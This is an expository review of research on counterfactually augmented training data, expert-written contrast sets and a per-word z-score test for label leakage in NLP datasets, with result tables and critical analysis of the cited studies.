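Researchers can also test the model on real text. If it is right, noise on the causal feature should push a classifier toward spurious cues and hurt its accuracy out of domain, while noise on the noncausal feature should push it toward the causal one. Kaushik and colleagues replaced words in the training texts with random words from the vocabulary, choosing either the words that editors had changed or the words they had left alone. For NLI, they used SNLI pairs in which people had marked the words that justify the label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when noise replaced all the words of one kind.

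| Model and test set | Noise on edited or marked words | Noise on all other words |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, film reviews (same source) | about −11 | about −10 |
| SVM, Yelp | −28.7 | +1.5 |
| BERT, film reviews (same source) | −18.4 | −16.1 |
| BERT, Yelp | −31.4 | −13.6 |
| BERT, SNLI (same source) | −19.7 | −6.2 |
| BERT, two parts of MultiNLI | −22.3 and −25.4 | −4.8 and −5.1 |

The SVM behaved as the theory predicts. Without the edited words, it could still use patterns specific to film reviews, so its performance fell far more on Yelp than on film reviews. Without the other words, it did slightly better on Yelp than before.

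BERT's results fit less well. Noise on the unedited words lowered its accuracy on Yelp by 13.6 points, a large loss, though smaller than the loss from noise on the edited words. In NLI, noise on the unmarked words lowered accuracy by 2.3 to 5.5 points on all four test sets other than the ordinary SNLI one. The authors count this as support, because they predicted only a relative improvement, and the losses were much smaller than those from noise on the marked words. However, they kept only pairs with at least ten marked words, so many pairs had far more marked than unmarked words, and noise on the marked ones destroyed more of the text. Random words also remove information, besides shifting weight between features, so one would expect some loss from either kind of noise.

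The experiment better supports a narrower claim, that having people choose the words matters. When an attention-based classifier or a gradient-based score picked the "important" words instead, the results no longer followed the model's predictions. Highlighting seemed to work about as well as rewriting. With highlighted film reviews, adding noise to the highlighted words lowered the Yelp score of Longformer, a BERT-like model for long texts, by 26.4 points, while adding noise to the other words raised it by 3.9.

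### Equal amounts of ordinary data do as well

The first direct test on out-of-domain NLI found no advantage for CAD. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained RoBERTa on three sets:

- the 8,300 training pairs of CAD, which include the 1,700 originals;
- 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, drawn at random five times;
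- the 1,700 originals alone.

They trained 20 models on each training set, with randomly chosen settings, and compared their median scores on about 20,000 MultiNLI pairs. Models trained on CAD beat those trained on the 1,700 originals, but did no better than those trained on 8,300 ordinary pairs.

In two later studies, CAD did slightly better than ordinary data with BERT but no better with RoBERTa. In *PairCFR*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained RoBERTa seven times on ordinary data and seven times on CAD. Both gave 70.4% on one part of MultiNLI, while on the other, ordinary data gave 71.3% and CAD 70.8%. Joshi and He got 73.8% with ordinary SNLI data and 70.0% with CAD. With BERT, CAD was ahead by about a point in *PairCFR* and half a point in Joshi and He's study.

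Huang and colleagues suggest that CAD's lack of variety may explain the result. A rewrite repeats most of its original, so 8,300 pairs of CAD contain only 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the same number of ordinary pairs. The 1,700 originals contain 21,500 different sequences.

They also tested the models on challenge sets, which other researchers had built to test particular weaknesses. Models trained on CAD and on ordinary data did about equally well in most categories, but the CAD models did worse on negation. The negation test adds "and false is not true" to every MultiNLI hypothesis, which doesn't change the gold label but may confuse a model that takes "not" as a sign of contradiction. The CAD models also did worse on this test than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. Lack of variety can't explain that result, because the CAD set contains all of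 those originals. Adding the rewrites must have done some harm, most likely by strengthening negation as a cue for contradiction.

Joshi and He found the same drop on this test, where models trained on CAD scored 49.6% and models trained on ordinary data scored 57.5%. The added phrase is odd English, so they also collected natural MultiNLI pairs whose hypothesis contains a negation but doesn't contradict the premise. The gap on these pairs was about as large, with 55.7% for CAD and 63.3% for ordinary data.

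Huang and colleagues judge whether CAD is worth collecting by its cost. If rewriting a pair takes as long as writing a new one, as earlier work on data collection suggested, there is no obvious reason to pay for rewrites as training data. They still recommend rewrites for test sets, where the aim is to find a model's weaknesses.

### Features that no editor changed

Joshi and He tried to explain why the benefit that the theory predicts did not appear in the NLI experiments. Their toy model has a label *y* that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The robust features, whose relation to the label holds everywhere, cluster around +μ*r* for one label and −μ*r* for the other. The spurious features cluster around +μ*s* and −μ*s* in training, but their relation to the label can change at test time. Ordinary regression gives weight to both kinds because nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

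An ideal editor changes every robust feature to a value typical of the other label and leaves the spurious features unchanged. Each spurious value then appears once with each label, so the weight on the spurious features falls to zero, as it did for "horror" in the film reviews.

Problems arise when the editor changes only some of the robust features. The unedited ones then appear with the same value under both labels, so the regression gives them zero weight too. In Joshi and He's example, the premise describes a lady with "two children who are eating a pizza", and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. One editor makes the hypothesis a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". Another could have changed "two" to "three". A model that has seen only the first kind of edit learns to compare the verbs and to treat "two" as irrelevant, like "horror" in the film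 reviews. It may then keep its answer when the number changes. This is excessive invariance, the error that CAD was meant to fix.

According to Proposition 1 of Joshi and He's paper, training on the edited data in the toy model gives a larger error than training on ordinary data if *p*, the share of the robust signal that the editors change, is below (1 + √13)/6, or about 0.767. This share is the squared length of the edited part of μ*r* when the whole has length 1. The threshold assumes that the spurious signal also has length 1 and that all features have unit variance. The error is the average squared difference between a model's predictions and those of the ideal model, which uses only robust features, on data where the spurious features have become unrelated to the label.

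Solving the regressions from these assumptions gives the same qualitative result but a lower threshold. The model trained on ordinary data has an error of 1/6. The model trained on partly edited data has an error of (1 − *p*) ÷ (2(1 + *p*)), which is 1/2 if the editors change nothing robust, 0 if they change everything robust, and 1/6 at the threshold, *p* = 1/2. With either threshold, training on edited data increases the error in this theoretical model if the editors change only a small part of what determines the label.

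To look for the effect in real data, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on one type of NLI edit at a time, using 700 originals and their 700 rewrites. For comparison, they also trained it on an equal number of ordinary SNLI pairs. Each column below is a test set made from one type of edit, and the figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over five runs.

| Training data | Word replaced | Text inserted | Phrase replaced | Quantity changed | Negation changed | Text deleted |
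|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Text inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Models trained on word replacements or insertions were best on their own type of edit and did worse than the ordinary baseline on nearly all the others. Training on insertions lowered performance on changed negations by 14 points. Training on phrase replacements, a broad category that overlaps with the others, transferred best.

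The toy model predicts this result, but the training sets also differed in how many independent pairs they contained. The ordinary set had 1,400, while each edited set had 700 plus near copies of them. Some of the loss may therefore come from training on fewer different sentences, as Huang and colleagues suggested, rather than from learning that certain features are irrelevant. Joshi and He came closer to separating these two causes by keeping the total at 1,400 examples while gradually mixing in more types of edit. Accuracy on MultiNLI rose with the number of types.

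Their second dataset, BoolQ, fits the theory less well. It consists of yes/no questions about a passage, and Joshi and He replaced 683 of its 9,427 training examples with edited ones. Training on examples with replaced words raised accuracy on every type of edited question, including types the model had not trained on. On questions with a replaced phrase, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 80.8%. Training on examples with changed negations gave slightly lower accuracy than the baseline on two types and higher accuracy on the rest.

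### How far this reconciles the results

Joshi and He's account explains much of the disagreement over natural language inference. Counterfactually augmented data beat ordinary data on MultiNLI only when they trained on fewer than about 2,000 examples. Beyond that, more ordinary pairs kept adding new robust features, while more rewrites mostly repeated the same types of edit. Huang and colleagues used 8,300 examples, well past this point. They also used RoBERTa, which seems to benefit less than BERT from edits that show which words are relevant. The account explains less about the losses on negation. Those depend on which words editors added, and even a wide range of edits could strengthen a cue if the added words appear more often with one label.

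Joshi and He did not test sentiment, and the account doesn't directly explain why CAD helped there. The tasks may differ in how much an editor has to change. In NLI, one wrong detail can make a hypothesis false, so a minimal edit changes one robust feature and leaves the rest. Film reviewers usually express their verdict in several places, and an editor has to reverse or outweigh most of them. Sentiment edits would then be closer to the toy model's complete edits. The sentiment experiments also used only 3,414 training reviews, but the 2,000-example threshold may not apply to them because reviews are much longer than sentence pairs.

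The sentiment gains look smaller in later work. Qiu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa ten times on ordinary film reviews and ten times on the same amount of counterfactually augmented data (CAD). CAD raised BERT's average accuracy across Amazon, Twitter, Yelp and SST-2 from 85.4% to 86.3%, and RoBERTa's from 87.1% to 87.6%. On Yelp, both models were one to two points more accurate when trained on ordinary reviews.

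### Using the pairs during training

All these experiments mixed originals and rewrites during training as if they were unrelated examples. This discards the information about which rewrite belongs to which original, and therefore which change reversed the label.

Teney, Abbasnedjad and van den Hengel (2020), in *Learning What Makes a Difference from Counterfactual Examples and Gradient Supervision*, use that information directly. A neural network turns each text into a list of numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. At any point, the network's gradient is the direction in which its output changes fastest. For an original at *xᵢ* and its rewrite at *xⱼ*, the change that reversed the label is the step *xⱼ* − *xᵢ*. Gradient supervision adds a penalty when the gradient *g* at *xᵢ* does not point along this step:

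penalty = 1 − cos(g, xⱼ − xᵢ)

In the toy model with sentiment and genre, turning a negative review into a positive one moves it along the sentiment axis only. For a linear model, the gradient is the pair of weights. The ordinary weights at *s* = 1 (0.60 and 0.20) give a penalty of 0.05, and those at *s* = 3 (0.33 and 0.33) give 0.29. A model that puts no weight on genre has a penalty of zero. Training minimizes the usual loss plus a multiple of this penalty, which requires two extra backward passes through the network for each batch.

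Teney and colleagues tested this on small networks. Each figure is percentage accuracy on a test set from outside the training data.

| Training | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the rewrites | 78.6 | 61.0 | 82.8 | 46.0 |
| With the rewrites | 80.8 | 63.1 | 87.4 | 42.4 |
| With rewrites and gradient supervision | 81.6 | 65.4 | 88.8 | 46.8 |
| The same, with randomly matched pairs | 47.4 | 61.2 | 57.4 | 45.7 |

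For sentiment, gradient supervision added 0.8 to 2.3 points to the gain from the rewrites, and pairing examples at random ruined the classifier, so the true pairs provided useful information. On MultiNLI, adding the rewrites in the usual way lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, which agrees with the negative findings on NLI. Gradient supervision then raised accuracy by 4.4 points, more than making up for the loss. But random pairs produced 3.3 of those points, so most of the recovery did not depend on information about which change reversed the label.

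Qiu and colleagues also applied gradient supervision to larger pretrained models. Compared with ordinary training on CAD, it improved BERT and RoBERTa by 0.3 to 1.5 points. It lowered average accuracy on both tasks for T5, a Google model that treats every task as producing text.

PairCFR, Qiu and colleagues' own method, starts from a problem with the usual classification loss. An original and its rewrite share most of their words but have opposite labels. Weight on the shared words moves both predictions in the same direction, which helps with one and hurts with the other, so the quickest way to reduce the loss is to put weight on the edited words. The method keeps each original in the same training batch as its rewrites and adds a contrastive loss, which makes the network's internal representations of texts similar if they have the same label and dissimilar if they don't:

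contrastive loss = −log [ e^(s₊/τ) ÷ (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ]

Here *s*₊ is the similarity between a text and another with the same label, and each *s*₋ is its similarity to a differently labeled text in the batch. The constant τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. One of the differently labeled texts is the rewrite, which differs only in the edited words. The others differ throughout, so the network can also use the unedited words to tell them apart. A larger batch adds more of these other texts. As batch size increased, accuracy first rose and then leveled off or fell slightly, probably because the rewrites became a small part of the comparison.

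The table gives average out-of-domain accuracy over four sentiment sets and five NLI sets. Two existing methods apply a contrastive loss to ordinary data without rewrites, and the third column shows the better result in each row.

| Model and task | Ordinary data | Ordinary data with contrastive loss | CAD | PairCFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, sentiment | 85.4 | 86.4 | 86.3 | 87.7 |
| BERT, NLI | 52.4 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 55.6 |
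| RoBERTa, sentiment | 87.1 | 89.5 | 87.6 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa, NLI | 64.7 | 65.9 | 63.8 | 66.8 |

PairCFR improves on the usual way of training on CAD by one to three points. For RoBERTa, though, contrastive training on ordinary data gives much of the same improvement, and PairCFR beats it by 0.4 points on sentiment and 0.9 on NLI. BERT gains more, about three points on NLI, which again suggests that human rewrites help weaker models most. For BERT on NLI, keeping the pairs together added 0.8 points, the contrastive loss added 1.5, and the two combined added 2.9. The combined gain also depends on leaving neutral examples out of the contrastive loss, since including them lowered the average from 55.6% to 53.9%.

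Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of rewrites per original, using T5. The average over the NLI sets rose from 58.6% with one rewrite to 64.5% with four. They take this as evidence that diverse edits help, in agreement with Joshi and He, although the training data also grew from 3,300 to 8,300 pairs. Training on the set with four rewrites beat training on 20,000 ordinary SNLI pairs, which averaged 61.2%. Nearly all of that lead came from one challenge set on word overlap, where CAD scored 67.1% and ordinary data 52.9%. CAD led by only 1.5 and 0.2 points on the two parts of MultiNLI, and trailed by five points on the ordinary SNLI test set.

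## Contrast sets written by experts for ten datasets

Rewritten examples can also serve as test sets, as Huang and colleagues recommended. In 2020, Gardner and colleagues built such test sets for ten existing datasets, in a paper that also circulated as *Evaluating NLP Models via Contrast Sets*. Researchers rather than crowd workers wrote the edits, and in most cases they had created the dataset themselves.

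### A dataset with gaps

Gardner and colleagues illustrate the idea with a picture in which every possible input is a point on a plane, colored by its gold label. A model has to learn the winding border between the colors. But annotators leave gaps where they collect hardly any examples, so a much simpler border, perhaps a straight line, may separate the examples they do collect. The test set has the same gaps, so it can't expose a model that has learned the simpler border.

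One such gap is SNLI's lack of entailment pairs containing "sleeping", such as the invented pair "A man is napping on a bench" and "A man is sleeping".

Language varies in too many ways for anyone to fill every gap in a test set, so Gardner and colleagues closely examine small areas around individual examples. They take one test example, called the pivot, and write several similar variants, most of them on the other side of the true decision boundary. As in CAD, the edits must be small so that each variant keeps the pivot's spurious cues and misleads a model that relies on them.

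To put this in symbols, let *g*(*x*) be the gold label of an input *x* and *f*(*x*) the model's prediction. The model's decision boundary runs wherever *f* changes from one label to another, and the true boundary runs wherever *g* does. The local decision boundary around *x* is the part of it within a small distance ε of *x*. A contrast set for the pivot *x*₀ is a group of edited inputs near it:

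C(x₀) = {x₁, …, xₖ}, each within ε of x₀, usually with g(xⱼ) ≠ g(x₀)

The model passes the set if *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for the pivot and for all *k* edits. Then

contrast consistency = (contrast sets that the model passes) ÷ (all contrast sets)

For text, ε is only figurative because no formula measures the distance between two reviews. The experts decide what counts as close.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

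Suppose each of 100 pivots has one edited version, and a model gets 80 pivots and 60 edited versions right. It must then have got both versions right in at least 40 pairs (80 + 60 − 100) and at most 60. As with the SVM on revised film reviews, the two scores don't determine the exact number. If errors on the two versions were independent, it would be about 48 (0.8 × 0.6 × 100).

The model's position in this range depends on the kind of errors it makes. If the task has two labels and every edit reverses the gold label, a model that gives both versions the same answer gets exactly one right. At a consistency of 40%, the model has given the same answer twice in the other 60 pairs, so all its errors are due to excessive invariance. At 60%, it has given the same answer twice in only 20 pairs, and in the remaining 20 it changed its answer in the wrong direction. A model that never changes its answer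 after an edit has a consistency of zero, regardless of its accuracy on the pivots.

### How the researchers wrote the edits

Gardner and colleagues advise dataset creators to first list the abilities their dataset should test, and then edit test examples with that list in mind. This work varies from dataset to dataset, as three of the ten show.

DROP is a reading comprehension dataset whose questions require counting, sorting or arithmetic on Wikipedia passages about American football games, census results and wars. The crowd workers who wrote the questions followed patterns that make some questions easy. The most common answer to "How many" questions is 2, and when a question asks about the order of events, they usually happened in the order the passage mentions them. The researchers edited some questions to add reasoning steps. For example, they changed a question comparing a quarterback's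 first and last touchdown passes to one comparing his first with another player's shortest. They also reversed the meaning of words, changing "shortest" to "longest", and asked which countries did something instead of how many.

Their third strategy was to rearrange events. One passage reports that the Spanish regained Bahia in the spring of 1625 and repulsed the English at Cadiz that autumn. The editor moved the fight at Cadiz to the previous winter but left the sentences in the same order, so the event mentioned first no longer happened first. Other edits only swapped the two events in the question, which doesn't change the right answer. So contrast sets can contain some label-preserving edits, and a model fails those by being too sensitive.

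The task in NLVR2 is to decide whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. The researchers could edit either the sentence or the photographs. They changed "twice the number of dogs" to "three times the number of dogs", or replaced one photograph with a similar one from the web that showed a different number of dogs. Editing a sentence took about 30 seconds, and finding a new image took about two minutes.

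The third dataset tests dependency parsing, which means linking each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. Gardner and colleagues chose a classic ambiguity, whether a prepositional phrase describes the verb or the noun before it. In "We ate spaghetti with forks", the last two words describe the eating, but in "We ate spaghetti with meatballs" they describe the spaghetti. An annotator searched four collections of parsed English sentences for phrases like these and changed the noun after the preposition so that the phrase described the other word. For example, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" became "They demanded talks with great urgency", so the phrase now describes the demanding instead of the talks. Half of the 150 edits moved the phrase from the verb to the noun, and the other half did the reverse.

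Few sentences allow such an edit. The annotator also had to find a phrase that sounded natural and then correct the grammatical annotation, so each example took 10 to 15 minutes. Most datasets averaged one to three minutes per example, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 examples. DROP was among the quickest, with 947 edits in about 16 hours. Three people spent about 70 hours writing and checking 588 film reviews, or seven minutes per review. Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers took five minutes per review, not counting checking.

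### Why experts wrote them without a model

Gardner and colleagues prefer dataset creators to crowd workers for two main reasons. The creators know best which abilities the dataset should test, and they can distinguish edits that probe those abilities from edits that turn the example into a different task, which is hard to explain in instructions. Writing the edits takes little effort compared with building a dataset. Gardner and colleagues also think programs can't replace the creators, because a program would usually have to solve the task before it could reliably change the right answer.

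Gardner and colleagues also tell editors not to look at a model's predictions while they write. An editor who sees which edits fool a model will start to favor edits that exploit that model's particular weaknesses, and the finished set will be less useful for evaluating other models. This rule separates contrast sets from adversarial attacks. Gardner and colleagues do allow editors to try their first few edits on a model to find out which kinds are worth the time.

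Gardner and colleagues did not test how much harm a model in the process does. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a related practice, in which a model helps select the test examples. They used an algorithm called AFLite, which removes easy examples in rounds:

1. A partly trained model, the adversary, converts each example into a list of numbers.
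2. Many simple classifiers, each trained on a random part of the training data, predict the labels from these numbers.
3. AFLite removes the test examples that enough of the classifiers get right, and a new round begins. It stops when a round removes few training examples.

Phang and colleagues ran AFLite with 18 adversaries on four datasets. Most models labeled 80% to 90% of MultiNLI pairs correctly before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, none scored above 45%, and guessing among the three labels would give about 33%. The ranking of the models depended on which adversary was used, and a model did much worse if it came from the same pretrained model as the adversary. AFLite also kept a disproportionate number of examples on which human annotators had disagreed.

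Some of the reshuffling may be noise, since a few examples can decide the order if every model scores between 35% and 45%. Filtering existing examples also differs from having people write new ones while a model responds. Phang and colleagues checked two datasets written the second way and saw signs of the same bias against the adversary, but two are too few for a firm conclusion.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) makes the more basic objection that absolute scores on such test sets are meaningless as measures of what a model can do. If annotators keep only the questions that a model gets wrong, the model will score zero whether they had to try two questions or two thousand to find each one.

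Models still had some influence on Gardner and colleagues' sets. Two of the ten datasets, DROP and Quoref, were built using existing models to filter out questions that those models could answer. The pivots from these two datasets went through that filter, but the edits did not.

### Results on the ten datasets

For each dataset, Gardner and colleagues took a model that was at or near the best of the time, trained it on the ordinary training set and tested it on both the original test set and the edited examples. Most of the models build on a pretrained language model such as BERT or RoBERTa.

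| Dataset and task | Model | Edits / sets | Original test | Edits | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2: is a sentence true of two photos? | LXMERT | 994 / 479 | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb: is a film review positive? | BERT | 488 / 488 | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
| MATRES: which of two events came first? | CogCompTime 2.0 | 401 / 239 | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English: which word does a phrase belong to? | Biaffine parser with ELMo | 150 / 150 | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
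| Perspectrum: does an argument support a claim? | RoBERTa | 217 / 217 | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP: questions about numbers in a passage | MTMSN | 947 / 623 | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref: questions that turn on who a pronoun refers to | XLNet-QA | 700 / 415 | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES: applying a cause and effect to a new situation | RoBERTa | 974 / 974 | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
| BoolQ: yes/no questions about a passage | RoBERTa | 339 / 70 | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
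| MC-TACO: which answers about time are plausible? | RoBERTa | 646 / 646 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

DROP and Quoref use F1, which gives partial credit when an answer shares words with the gold answer. ROPES and MC-TACO give credit only for an exact match. The other scores are percentages of correct predictions. On DROP, Quoref and ROPES, a model passes a contrast set if its F1 is above 0.8 on every member.

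Every model scored lower on the edited examples, with drops ranging from 4.6 points on Perspectrum to 25.7 on DROP. Gardner and colleagues warn against ranking the datasets by these drops because the models, metrics and kinds of edit differ between datasets.

They sorted 100 of the DROP edits by type to find out what caused the 25.7-point drop. The model scored 67.5 on questions with added reasoning steps, 53.2 on questions with reversed meanings and 47.3 on those with rearranged events. Rearranging events lowered the score most even though, unlike adding steps, it requires no extra reasoning. This suggests that the model relied on assuming that a passage tells events in the order they happened, a shortcut that fails when events are rearranged. Only 25 of the 100 edits rearranged events, so the 20-point difference between those and the edits that added steps is rough.

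A similar breakdown for MATRES, which contains news articles, showed smaller differences. The model was right on 66.5% of the edits that changed the order in which two events appear in the text, and on 60.0% of those that changed a word like "once" to "before".

On IMDb, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.8% on the original reviews to 84.2% on the edited ones. Its consistency was 77.8%, about the lowest that these accuracies allow, so it almost never got both versions of a review wrong. Nearly all of its failures, roughly 22% of pairs, were therefore cases of excessive invariance, in which it gave both versions the same answer even though the edit had changed the correct one. However, a model this accurate would rarely get both versions wrong even by chance.

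### The parser that kept its answer

The parsing result needs one check before any arithmetic. The score of 64.7% could refer to a general test set, in which case it would not be comparable with the 46.0% on the edits. The appendix settles this. The 64.7% is the parser's accuracy on the same 150 phrases in their original sentences, so the percentages convert into counts:

| | Edited phrase right | Edited phrase wrong | Total |
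|---|---|---|---|
| **Original phrase right** | 26 | 71 | 97 |
| **Original phrase wrong** | 43 | 10 | 53 |
| **Total** | 69 | 81 | 150 |

The parser got both versions right in 26 of the 150 pairs (17.3%). If its errors were independent, it would have done so in about 45 pairs, or 30% (0.647 × 0.460). An even higher number might be expected, because a difficult sentence usually remains difficult after a small edit. In 114 pairs the parser got exactly one version right, as happens when a parser picks the same word both times and the right answer changes.

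Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser can almost never change its attachment in response to the phrase. The counts suggest a slightly weaker conclusion, that it kept its choice in about three quarters of the pairs, assuming it always chose one of the two plausible words. They think the parser has a preferred attachment for each combination of verb, noun and preposition, so that in "demanded talks with" it attaches "with" to the same word, either "demanded" or "talks", whatever comes next. A simpler bias, such as always choosing the noun, can't explain the results, because it would have given 50% on both the originals and the edits.

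No other dataset shows this pattern as clearly. On the four other datasets with one edit per pivot, consistency is within about three points of what it would be if errors were independent.

The parser's architecture had scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark, and Gardner and colleagues suggest that such scores overstate its ability. But much of the gap between 95.7% and 46.0% existed before any phrases were edited. The benchmark covers all words, most of which are easy to attach. On prepositions in general, by the measure used here, the parser scored 79% in the original data. Selecting ambiguous phrases lowered this to 64.7%, and editing them lowered it by another 18.7 points. The contrast set is more useful for showing why the parser fails, since a combination like "demanded talks with" is so rare that an ordinary test set will hardly ever contain it with two different endings.

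### How people did on the same edits

Models might do worse on contrast sets because the edited examples are harder or have worse labels. To check, Gardner and colleagues tested themselves on at least 100 original examples and as many edited ones from each of four datasets. Nobody answered examples they had written.

| Dataset | People: original / edited | Change for people | Change for the model |
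|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 94.3 / 93.9 | −0.4 | −9.6 |
| Perspectrum | 91.5 / 90.3 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| Quoref | 95.2 / 88.4 | −6.8 | −15.1 |
| ROPES | 76.0 / 73.0 | −3.0 | −15.2 |

In the table, people did equally well on both versions of IMDb, so harder reviews can't be the main reason for the model's drop. Gardner and colleagues call human performance comparable on all four datasets, but on Quoref it fell by 6.8 points, nearly half the model's drop. Some of that may be chance in a sample of this size, but some of the edited examples also look harder. The researchers added steps to Quoref's questions and replaced names in the passages with rarer ones. For example, "What is the first name of the person who destroys Tung-Tze?" became a question about the last name of the person "who is with the one that destroys Tung-Tze".

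This goes against Gardner and colleagues' advice that contrast sets should probe the original task more thoroughly without introducing new difficulties. They report no human scores for DROP, which also received extra reasoning steps, or for MC-TACO, where the model's score fell by 24 points. A rise in difficulty is therefore hardest to rule out for the two datasets with the largest declines in model score in the paper.

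### Expert and crowd edits of the same reviews

For IMDb, Gardner and colleagues edited the same 488 test reviews that Kaushik and colleagues' crowd workers had revised. They also used the same BERT setup and training data to compare the two kinds of edit fairly, but they did not report a score on the crowd's revisions. Their BERT scored 84.2% on the expert edits. In the earlier paper, BERT scored 88.3% on the crowd's revisions after training on 19,000 original reviews. Gardner and colleagues' model scored 93.8% on the unedited test reviews, close to the earlier model's 93.2%, which suggests that both were trained on the same reviews. If so, the expert edits were about four points harder for BERT than the crowd's.

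*CREST* (2023) later tested a classifier trained on ordinary IMDb reviews on both sets. Averaged over five runs, it scored 91.4% on the crowd-revised set and 88.5% on the expert one. Accuracy was again lower on the expert set, but the scores may not be directly comparable, because the crowd-revised set may also contain unedited reviews. When *CREST* added human-written rewrites to the training data, accuracy rose by 1.5 points on the crowd-revised set and 1.9 on the expert set. A model that had only learned the crowd's writing style should have gained less on the experts' reviews. However, both gains are about as large as the variation between runs.

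The experts' published examples suggest why their edits might be harder. One negative review complains that a film "seems astonishingly to subtract from itself" and ends up as a fraction of the sum of its parts. In the positive version, the film benefits from itself and comes to more than the sum of its parts. The editor kept the arithmetic joke but reversed its result, so the sentiment depends on whole phrases. In another review, the writer "was extremely tolerant, and sat through the entire film". The editor changed "tolerant" to "amused" but kept a remark that the film had got a bad review in the newspaper.

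A third expert edit is clumsier. It changes "the greatest film I saw in 2002" to "the most horrendous film I saw in 2002" and describes the film as making "a less than beautiful artistic act". Schmaltz found odd phrasing in both the experts' and the crowd workers' reviews. Choosing carefully which phrases to change may matter more than the editor's profession, but nobody has tested this by giving experts and crowd workers identical instructions.

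### What a contrast set can't establish

If a model fails a contrast set, its decision boundary must be wrong somewhere near the pivot. A model with a faulty boundary can still pass, because the experts label only a handful of the many possible variants. Gardner and colleagues therefore say that contrast sets have only negative predictive power, and note that ordinary and adversarial test sets have the same limitation.

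They don't quite keep to this themselves when they infer, from the fairly high consistency on IMDb and Perspectrum, that existing models already capture the relevant abilities relatively well. This inference is risky for Perspectrum because annotators negated each claim, for example by changing "Should uniforms be worn at school" to "Should uniforms be banned at school", which reverses whether a given argument supports it. A model could pass many of these sets by reversing its answer whenever a claim contains a word like "banned" or "drop", and a consistency of 78.8% doesn't rule that out.

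The result also depends on what the experts thought to test. The parsing set covers a single kind of ambiguity. BoolQ's questions come from Google searches, and Gardner and colleagues concede that such questions have no clear set of intended abilities, so the editor had little guidance on what to test. Experts can also mislabel their own edits. One edited BoolQ question asks whether the film *The Fate of the Furious* is "the first of multiple movies", and the gold answer is yes, although the passage mentions plans for the ninth and tenth films in the series. A second annotator had verified the set. There are no human scores for BoolQ, so we can't tell how common such errors are.

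Adding a contrast set after a dataset's release may also introduce bias. Someone who does this has probably read about the failures of existing models and may aim at those, even without running a model. Gardner and colleagues want creators to publish contrast sets together with a new dataset, and so state in advance what a model must do to satisfy them. But all ten of their own sets were added later, so the drops in the table may be somewhat larger than creators would have found if they had written the edits before any model existed.

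Consistency also falls as contrast sets grow, even if the model stays the same. A model that gets each example right 90% of the time, with independent errors, will pass 81% of sets with two members, 73% with three and 53% with six. IMDb has one edit per pivot and BoolQ has almost five, so we can't conclude from consistency of 77.8% on IMDb and 59.0% on BoolQ that models handle reviews better than yes/no questions.

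For BoolQ, independent errors would have produced a consistency of only about 17%, so RoBERTa's errors must have been concentrated in a few sets. It got about 98 of the 339 edited questions wrong, all in the 29 or so sets that it failed, an average of more than three per set. RoBERTa evidently failed on particular passages or topics, whereas the parser failed to change its answer. Both problems lower accuracy on the edits, but the first raises consistency above the value that independent errors would give, while the second lowers it below that value.

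The need for experts has limited the method's spread. Gardner and colleagues mention one early successor, a Hebrew set by Shmidman and colleagues for identifying which of several possible forms a written word represents. But when *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024) compared machine-written contrast sets with expert ones on three datasets, it found an expert set for IMDb but none for AG News (a collection of news articles sorted by topic) or SNLI.

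## Testing whether single words give away the label

The contrast-set paper attributed its parser's failures to fixed preferences for certain word combinations. A parser could learn such preferences from training data in which one attachment is more common for a given verb and preposition. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) introduced a statistical test for such correlations that also works for single words. The test relies on a strict assumption about what a good dataset looks like, which several researchers soon disputed.

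### No word should be informative by itself

Gardner and colleagues call a task a competency problem if no single feature of the input gives any information about the label. In most of their analysis, a feature is the presence of a word. For every word *x* and every label *y*,

p(y | x) = 1 ÷ (number of labels)

In a sentiment dataset with two labels, half of the reviews containing "amazing" would therefore have to be negative.

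In real reviews, "amazing" correlates with a positive label, but Gardner and colleagues argue that this mostly reflects how often reviewers choose the word when they like a film. Understanding a review means working out how its words combine. "Amazing" can follow "not" or be sarcastic, so a competent reader doesn't judge the review from that word alone. They add that researchers already take this view of NLI and find it disturbing that "cat" or "sleeping" predicts the label.

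Gardner and colleagues concede that a developer who only wants accurate sentiment labels should use the correlation between the word "amazing" and the label. They want to remove that correlation when the aim is to test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment.

### A z-score for each word

The test compares the share of a word's occurrences that have a given label, p̂, with the share the assumption predicts, p₀. It divides the difference by the amount of variation to expect from chance in *n* occurrences:

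z = (p̂ − p₀) ÷ √(p₀(1 − p₀) ÷ n)

Suppose a word occurs 400 times in a dataset with two labels, 260 of them in positive texts. Then p̂ is 260/400, or 0.65, and p₀ is 0.5. The denominator is √(0.25 ÷ 400), or 0.025, so z = 0.15 ÷ 0.025 = 6. With three labels, as in NLI, p₀ would be one third and the same counts would give a z-score of 13.4.

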